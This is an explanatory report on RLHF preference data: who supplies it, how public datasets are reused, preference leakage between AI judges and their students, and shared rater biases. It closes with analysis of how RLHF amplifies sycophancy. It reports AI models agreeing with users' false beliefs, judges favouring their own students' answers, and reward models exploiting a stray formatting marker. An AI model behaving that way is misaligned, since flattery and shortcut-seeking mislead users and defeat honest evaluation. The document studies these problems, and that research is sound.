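Labs can keep their data separate in several ways. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. Doing so avoids the vendor's margin, keeps a lab's priorities secret and uses its own staff's expertise, for example in AI research. A lab with a popular product can also turn its users' activity into training tasks.

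Labs that buy human data often use several suppliers. In another article, The Information reports that OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team, while Anthropic has tried many start-ups and its individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts. These smaller contracts are worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. With dozens of suppliers, any one vendor's quirks affect only a small part of the training data, but using more vendors doesn't remove preferences that raters everywhere share.

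Buyers also test the data they buy. Huxiu's two reports describe Chinese developers that train models with and without a vendor's data, measure the difference and blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. This should remove a lot of padding and careless work, but it may not remove a bias towards length or flattery, since data with that bias can still raise a model's score on the tests a lab cares about.

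Confidentiality limits what the labs learn from one another, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how much of their purchased data is the same, and no public dataset shows this. The customer lists show that OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from Mercor. To measure the overlap, a researcher would need project records that show who rated the data, under whose instructions, and whether the vendor resold the results.

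## Which public preference datasets are reused, and by whom?

The data labs buy from vendors is confidential, but anyone can download the public preference datasets and check which pairs they share. Researchers and smaller developers use these datasets to train reward models or to run DPO. They repeatedly use the same few datasets, and some of the newer ones consist largely of older ones.

### Datasets with human judges

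Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("HH" for "helpful and harmless") in April 2022. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two answers at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

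HH-RLHF holds about 162,000 comparisons. When Anthropic reviewed its raters on the Mechanical Turk marketplace, about 20 of them accounted for roughly 80% of the data. Raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average. Anthropic did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. Developers who reuse HH-RLHF train their models on these same judgments.

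NVIDIA bought ratings from vendors and then published them. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 American raters working through Scale AI scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) defined a 4 for helpfulness as an answer that fully matched the spirit of the request, and a 0 as one that missed the point completely.

The latest version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used a much broader pool of more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science and software. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering makes the labels more consistent but removes minority preferences.

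Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Researchers use its votes as both training data and a test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 popular public datasets and tested them all on seven benchmarks. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes finished in the bottom third overall, but came first on the benchmark made of other Arena votes. It had probably learned what Arena's voters like, which can differ from what makes an answer good. Researchers also reuse smaller sets of the votes. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses 5,240 Arena pairs that come with both human choices and those of 32 language models.

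PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has a more varied group of raters. It records how 1,500 people in 75 countries scored answers from 21 models and links the scores to a survey of each person's background and views. It is not among the popular datasets that Liu and colleagues compared.

### GPT-4 as the judge

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters. They took about 64,000 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness data.

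Preference data labelled by models is attractive because it is cheap. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. He credits UltraFeedback, a model-labelled dataset, with starting the wide use of DPO. Hugging Face, for example, trained its chat model Zephyr on UltraFeedback pairs in 2023.

Lambert also cites a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. When many people label data, some of their errors go in opposite directions and cancel out in training. GPT-4's biases affect all its labels, so collecting more labels from it doesn't help. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families so that a family's style would not always go with high scores, but this doesn't correct for GPT-4's own bias toward certain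 styles.

GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it graded some of its own answers. The pool included open models such as Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. They add that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of GPT-4's labels. NVIDIA's datasets have a permissive licence, which makes them safer for companies to use.

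| Dataset | Released | Size | Who judged | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 162,000 comparisons | Crowd workers | Anthropic's models |
| Chatbot Arena votes | From 2023 | Releases include sets of 55,000 and 100,000 votes | Volunteers | Models from many companies |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 256,000 scored answers | GPT-4 | 17 models, including GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 10,459 prompts | About 200 raters, through Scale AI | An NVIDIA model |
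| PRISM | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 21 models |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | About 10,000 pairs | Paid raters | NVIDIA models, Mixtral and people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 6,400 raters, through Scale AI and Translated | 17 models with permissive licences |

### Datasets inside datasets

In 2024, the Chinese company Skywork AI released a collection of about 82,000 preference pairs made entirely from public sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 17% of the pairs have human labels, and about half of those come from HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labelled another 10%. The remaining 73% come from the Magpie datasets, in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the better answer.

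ArmoRM had itself learned partly from GPT-4. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers trained its scores on eight datasets, the largest of which, UltraFeedback, supplied about two-fifths of the examples. GPT-4's preferences may have indirectly influenced most of Skywork's labels, though neither paper tests this. Length bias is less likely than other preferences to have been passed on, because ArmoRM's developers noticed that most of its scores rose with verbosity and subtracted a penalty that brought the correlation to zero on UltraFeedback's answers.

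Academic researchers built a larger collection, Preference 700K, in the same year. It combines eight datasets, including HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and more than half of its labels come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Skywork then included both its own earlier collection and Preference 700K in SynPref-40M (2025), which pools 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources. A developer who combined Preference 700K with UltraFeedback for variety would train on many of the same pairs twice.

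The same pair of answers can have opposite labels in two datasets, so training on them can teach opposite preferences. For SynPref-40M, Skywork removed exact duplicates, used a mixture of models from several companies to label many pairs again, and reversed labels that conflicted with its best reward models' predictions. People who checked a sample of the reversals agreed with 92% of them. Measuring the overlap between two datasets therefore requires comparing their labels as well as their text.

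Reuse also spreads plain mistakes. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30% of Skywork's first collection, the rejected answers consistently contain a stray formatting marker and the chosen answers never do. A reward model can rank all these pairs correctly by detecting the marker, without learning anything about quality. The flaw is in Magpie Ultra, one of the Magpie sets. Skywork had already removed about 5,000 of its pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but this cleaning evidently left the marker in.

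These collections strongly influenced open reward models. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on the same base model or used very similar training data. The InternLM2 series is one exception to the reliance on public data, as its developers used 2.4 million private pairs.

The older labels are still in use. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) represents human preferences for helpfulness and honesty with reward models trained on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. For honesty, this means GPT-4's 2023 scores substitute for human opinion.

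### Do AI judges favour their own students?

An AI judge that favours answers in its own style may also favour other models that have learned that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned three copies of the base model Mistral-7B, one on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The teachers then judged these student models' answers to two sets of test questions.

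The leakage score compares two judges. For the student that learned from GPT-4o, with Gemini as the other judge, it is

(win rate given by GPT-4o − average of the two judges' win rates) / average of the two judges' win rates

The final score is the mean of this figure and the matching one for Gemini's student. If each judge picks its own student 60% of the time, each student has a win rate of 60% from its teacher and 40% from the other judge, which averages 50%. The teacher's rate is 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%.

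| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama are ambiguous. Perhaps neither judge favoured its own student, but the score would also be zero if both judges preferred the same answers. Such shared preferences would be more concerning for the spread of biases, and this measure can't detect them.

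Much of the leakage came from the students' writing style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove that style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

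These results come from students that imitated a teacher's writing. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 mostly graded other models' answers. That is closer to another condition in the experiment, where Mistral-7B learned through DPO from pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had judged. Leakage there was only 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. If this holds more widely, training on a rival's answers spreads its preferences much more effectively than training on its grades. Mixing in other data reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since leakage rose steadily with the teacher's share of the data, with no clear threshold.

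Leakage also depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. It was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges.

There is less evidence from real leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an early version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, ranks that model one place higher than Arena's human voters do, and ranks three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher. Differences this small, across only four models, could easily have other causes.

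Li and colleagues have better evidence from pairs of answers that people had already judged. One answer in each pair came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on output from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 wrongly picked that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Calibrating GPT-4's judgments on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. So a developer can correct much of this bias if it has reliable human labels to compare with.

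### Who is outside this web

Liu and colleagues (2024) report that Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) on about 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million of its own. Many of the public comparisons came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. According to Cui and colleagues, the public data also included OpenAI's WebGPT dataset, in which raters paid by OpenAI compared answers to questions. Some of those raters' judgments therefore helped train a competitor's model.

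More recent reports mostly describe preference labels that labs make or buy for themselves, as DeepSeek did for R1, Microsoft for MAI-Thinking-1 and Ai2 for Olmo 3. NVIDIA is the main exception, as it trained its open Nemotron models on its public HelpSteer data. The system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and the report on Gemini 2.5 don't identify the preference datasets used.

Closed labs could be using public sets without disclosing it, but they have little reason to rely on them. Most of these sets contain answers from models that are weak by current standards, and the leading labs can afford new comparisons of their own models' answers. Lambert says these labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds in *Lecture 8* that vendor contracts often restrict the release of such data, and that outsiders normally don't see the instructions given to raters. OpenAI published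 its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a copy.

Most documented reuse of public preference datasets is among academic projects and open models. A closed lab is more likely to pick up a rival's preferences by using the rival's model as a judge or training on its answers than by training on the public HH-RLHF dataset.

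## Do separate groups of raters show the same biases?

InstructGPT's raters all came from one pool, so the preferences they shared could have been specific to that pool or common to people in general. Public datasets allow a wider comparison because they include judgments from Anthropic's crowd workers, Chatbot Arena's volunteers and Reddit users who vote on comments. These groups judged different answers, under different instructions or none, so a bias they all show is unlikely to come from any one vendor.

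### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A formula fitted to these comparisons correctly predicted raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

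The same team showed crowd workers 266 misconceptions. For each, five workers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and an answer that corrected and explained it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, and they had no internet access, so when they chose wrong, it was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was right. The test was also severe, because a reward model had picked the agreeing answers from thousands of attempts.

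*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claim. The judge also assessed whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The study covered about 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

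| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time overall among both Anthropic's crowd workers (HH-RLHF) and Chatbot Arena's volunteers, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

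Chatbot Arena's voters and HH-RLHF's raters differ when the user is wrong. Arena's voters strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred them only slightly. When the stakes of the claim were higher, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. One plausible reason is that Arena's voters typed the questions themselves, so they may enjoy hearing that they were right. HH-RLHF's raters were paid to play the part of a user and had less at stake.

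The overall gaps ran in the same direction with two other AI judges, but some of the narrower categories may be small, since the researchers reported any with more than 100 examples. Two of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well always guessing the longer answer predicted which answer people preferred. The guess was right 55.7% of the time for OpenAI's paid raters in WebGPT, and 59.6% of the time for Stack Exchange users, who had voted for free on answers to technical questions. The two groups had little in common, yet both leaned towards longer answers.

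That doesn't mean either group liked length itself. A longer technical answer may contain a worked example that deserves the extra votes. WebGPT's figure is close to the 55% in the earlier example of a length bias, but that example assumed two equally good answers, and the answers in these datasets weren't matched for quality.

The third dataset Singhal and colleagues studied, RLCD, had no human raters. Researchers prompted a model to write a good answer and a bad one, and labelled each pair accordingly. The good answer was longer in 63.1% of pairs, the highest share among the three datasets. So the way answers are produced can make preference data favour length before anyone judges the answers.

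Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no length bias in comparisons made by people or by GPT-3.5. In both cases, the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones. But they capped every answer at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, whereas the average answer had 169 tokens in WebGPT and 236 in the Stack Exchange data. Their raters may have had no preference for longer answers, or the answers may have been too short for padding to make a difference. If the cap explains the result, a lab could reduce the bias by changing the answers it sends to raters, without replacing the raters.

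### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Separate groups of crowd workers, recruited through Prolific, then rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they sounded. Across 1,500 answers, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, because good answers may sound more assured.

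Their comparison of error counts is stronger evidence. The researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves and found that the workers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The comparison left out refusals, so they can't explain this difference.

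Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment by the same team, over 97% of the time workers marked down answers that belonged to a different question. But when other workers rated the answers' overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals, which take less effort to spot.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the chosen and rejected answers of existing preference datasets. They found that raters tended to reject answers that expressed doubt. They had expected raters to favour certainty, but found no such preference. Similarly, in Hosking and colleagues' ratings, assertive answers scored only slightly above ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. Raters seem mainly to penalise hedging, so a model trained on these choices might drop its caveats without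 adding expressions of certainty.

### Searching seven datasets for unknown preferences

All of these researchers chose a bias and then looked for it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used software to generate candidate features. They applied it to HH-RLHF, PRISM, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 preference mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results concern taste and judgment.

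Their method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret it directly. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each of these lists from a few features. It had 32 features for each dataset but could use only about four per pair of answers, which pushes each feature towards capturing one recognisable difference.

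GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what the answers differed in, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model applied it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the results didn't match its values. About 20 of the 32 features survived in a typical dataset. Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature related to raters' choices:

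P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × z + c × d)

Here z is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does, d is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. Including d separates the feature's effect from that of length, so a preference for headings should not appear just because answers with headings are longer. The table gives some of the results for five datasets as changes in an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

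| Dataset | Raters favoured | Raters disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definitive opinions (−8); declining to give any view on controversial topics (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusals (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
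| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of abstract advice (+17) | Prose instead of lists (−48); a focus on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Definitive answers (+8); slang and informality (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |

Across the datasets, raters preferred direct, relevant answers and favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. Raters in several groups disliked uncertainty, which supports the earlier findings on hedging. But the features measured combine expressing doubt with failing to answer, so a rater who rejects "I'm not sure what you mean" may not object to a careful estimate.

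Each dataset had its own features, so Movva and colleagues also had an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of the five datasets. Some preferences reversed between datasets, so a developer who mixes them is training on contradictory preferences about tone. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature tested. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters preferred answers that didn't.

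The two groups of raters disagree most clearly about refusals. HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, while Arena's voters usually chose the model that complied, even when its answer was toxic. Movva and colleagues tested a simple fix. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the contrast between refusing and complying was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the edited data. This raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing scores 25%, from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the test's other subjects.

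The original reward model scored far below chance, so it had learned to rate unsafe answers higher. The repaired model was still wrong more than half the time. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer can remove much of one group's bias by correcting a small number of labels, without discarding the dataset.

The features describe some datasets much better than others. They achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF's raters. The features are also correlations, and their labels can be misleading. For example, Community Alignment's raters seem hostile to sustainability, although three-quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that the rejected answers had brought up the environment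 where it was irrelevant, such as in reply to someone who wanted help building a website.

### Disagreement within a group

An average preference can hide a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements to find the causes. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%.

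Raters prefer long answers on average, but many individual raters prefer short ones. Two labs are more likely to see the same overall preference if that preference is lopsided and each lab hires many raters. Suppose 55% of people prefer longer answers. If a lab picks 20 raters at random, there is a one in four chance that most of them will prefer shorter answers. With 500 raters, the chance falls to about 1%. Labs that hire small groups can end up with opposite biases by chance, while large groups will usually share the public's bias. HH-RLHF may be more like a small group, since a few raters supplied much of its data.

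Strong majority preferences show up even in small groups of raters. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, and this was the most divisive feature they found in that dataset. A random group of 20 would include about four raters who prefer paragraphs and would still clearly favour lists.

People who disagree about which answer is better may still draw on the same few reasons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for voters' choices in 18,319 Arena comparisons. More than 89% of the nearly 4,500 suggested reasons fit into 21 categories. These include reasons for choosing both long and short answers, with thoroughness appearing in 39% of comparisons and conciseness in 15%.

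The researchers then showed 50 people from Prolific some of the comparisons and asked why the winning answer had won. These people chose "other reasons" only about 8% of the time. This suggests that the 21 categories sound plausible to outsiders, though the original voters may have had different reasons.

### Biases that agreement checks would miss

Labs and vendors often measure how much raters agree, and some drop the pairs that raters disagree on. This catches individual mistakes but not ones that every rater makes. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But in the team's later experiment, workers who marked errors missed many of them.

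Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could cause mistakes of this kind. Their concern is the rater's state during the work, such as mood, attention and strain, which may change what the same person prefers. If s stands for that state, the preference that enters the data is an average over all the states in which people worked:

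average over s of σ( r(A, s) − r(B, s) )

where r(A, s) is the value that a rater in state s gives to answer A. If raters have good and bad days at random, and these push their choices in different directions, the effects mostly cancel as the dataset grows. If most of them work under the same strain for months, and it pushes their choices in the same direction, the effect remains however many labels the lab buys.

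Agreement between raters can even rise as the data gets worse, so a manager who looks only at agreement could mistake the decline for an improvement. Suppose two rested raters, judging independently, each choose the more soothing of two equally good answers half the time. They agree on 50% of pairs. If exhaustion makes both choose the soothing answer 65% of the time, they agree on 54.5%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they report no measured effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers. The two groups may overlap, since a vendor could move the same worker between jobs. Some of the proposed tests need records of raters' hours, breaks and earlier tasks, which vendors hold and outsiders normally can't see. If the effect exists,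 changing vendors would not remove it unless working conditions changed too.

### Common judgment or a common task

A bias that appears in unrelated groups of raters could come from the way people think or from the task that labs give them. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, notes that well-known flaws in human reasoning can mislead most or all raters, and that vague instructions can lead them to judge something slightly different from what the researchers intended.

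Bansal and colleagues found that the way people are asked to rate answers can strongly affect which answer they prefer. They asked people either to score answers separately from 1 to 7 or to choose between two answers side by side. The two methods gave conflicting results for 58% of 500 comparisons, although this includes cases where only one method produced a tie. In some cases, people gave the more detailed answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together. Most labs that train reward models use side-by-side choices, so they could share the effects of that format even if they have no raters in common.

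Another possible cause is typicality bias, a preference for text that sounds familiar. Raters with this bias would favour phrasing that base models are already likely to produce, which could make different labs' models sound more alike. None of the experiments above measured it.

Raters' dislike of hedging is the bias most likely to remain if a lab changes vendors. It appears among Prolific workers, Anthropic's crowd workers, PRISM's international raters and Arena's volunteers. Unrelated groups also show a mild preference for longer answers, though this may partly reflect real quality or the way people produced the answers. These groups don't represent people in general. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and Movva and colleagues analysed only English conversations.

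The preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims and the dislike of refusals vary much more between datasets. A lab that trained on Arena's votes would be more exposed to both than one that trained on HH-RLHF. But the datasets differ in their instructions and answers as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show that the raters cause the difference. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values, but offered them different kinds of answers to choose between. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to express diverse values.

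A lab could separate these causes by sending the same pairs of answers to two vendors, with half of each vendor's raters working under one set of instructions and half under another. If only one vendor's raters showed the bias, whichever instructions they used, replacing that vendor would help. If raters at both vendors showed it under only one set of instructions, the lab could rewrite those instructions and keep its raters. If all four groups showed it, the lab would have to look for the cause in the answers, the side-by-side format or human judgment.

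## How does a small rater bias become a large change in a model?

Most rater biases that researchers have measured are mild. For example, when one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it 52% to 59% of the time, depending on the dataset. A model trained on such choices can still agree with false beliefs far more often than before, because reinforcement learning keeps making high-scoring answers more likely until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how large the change should be and what it depends on.

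### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. For simplicity, assume that every agreeing answer earns 0.20 points more than every correcting one. The ideal RLHF model then multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/β).

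With a KL weight β of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training has odds of 0.43 (0.3/0.7). Training raises those odds to 1.17, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. A model that starts at 2% reaches only about 5%.

| KL weight β | Multiplier on the odds | Model that started at 30% | Model that started at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
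| 1 | 1.2 | 34% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% | 53% |

The multiplier is the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β, which is the fifth power when β is 0.2 and the twentieth when β is 0.05. If the KL penalty is weak enough, a preference that is barely visible in the data can determine almost every answer.

You can't tell from a published β alone how strongly training pushes a model toward high rewards, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. NVIDIA used no penalty (β = 0) in the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). A perfectly optimized model would then give only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Training stops before a real model gets that far, after about 800 steps in NVIDIA's case, so the formula can't predict how sycophantic the model becomes.

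### The theorem behind the example

Real answers earn many different rewards, and the paper's main theorem covers this general case. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(r/β). Both the covariance and the average are over the answers the starting model would give. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this β, so a β of 5 in their paper is 0.2 here. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so RLHF makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers.

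Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula can be split into parts:

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) accounts for most of the difference between the two models in the example. It is 0.21 for the model that starts at 30% and about 0.02 for the one that starts at 2%. A model that almost always corrects the user writes few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

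When the KL penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if

average r of agreeing answers > average r of correcting answers

This mean-gap condition can give the wrong direction when the penalty is weak, because rare answers with very high rewards then have a large effect. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, nine in ten corrections earn 0, and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, earns 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and with β at 2, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With β at 0.5, it falls to 7% because training strongly favours the excellent correction, so weakening the penalty doesn't always increase the bias.

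The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap equals the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Lopsided preferences count heavily in this average, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to create a bias toward it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average reward is about 0.1 points higher for correction.

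### The same bias in two labs

Two labs could use the same reward model and β, yet one lab's model could agree with a false belief 54% of the time and the other's 5%. The difference would come from how each model behaved before RLHF, which depends on its pretraining and SFT.

Starting rates also vary between questions, and models trained on much the same internet text will tend to be unsure about the same things. Suppose two labs' models each wrongly agree with the user 30% of the time on obscure questions and 2% of the time on familiar ones, with equal numbers of each kind. Suppose also that their errors on any given question are independent. Before RLHF, both models are wrong on the same question 4.5% of the time. After RLHF with the 55% preference and β at 0.2, that rises to 14.7%.

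After RLHF, the number of joint failures has tripled, but Bommasani and colleagues' ratio of joint failures to the number expected if failures were independent has fallen only from 1.8 to 1.7. A study that reported only this ratio would miss the increase.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken view. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

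The reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On most prompts they scored corrective answers higher, so RLHF should make a model less sycophantic there. The percentage is approximate because the two instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. A few questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, also have no false belief to correct.

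The researchers tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by using best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Meta used the same method for Llama 3. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the earlier scores had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where the scores had favoured correction.

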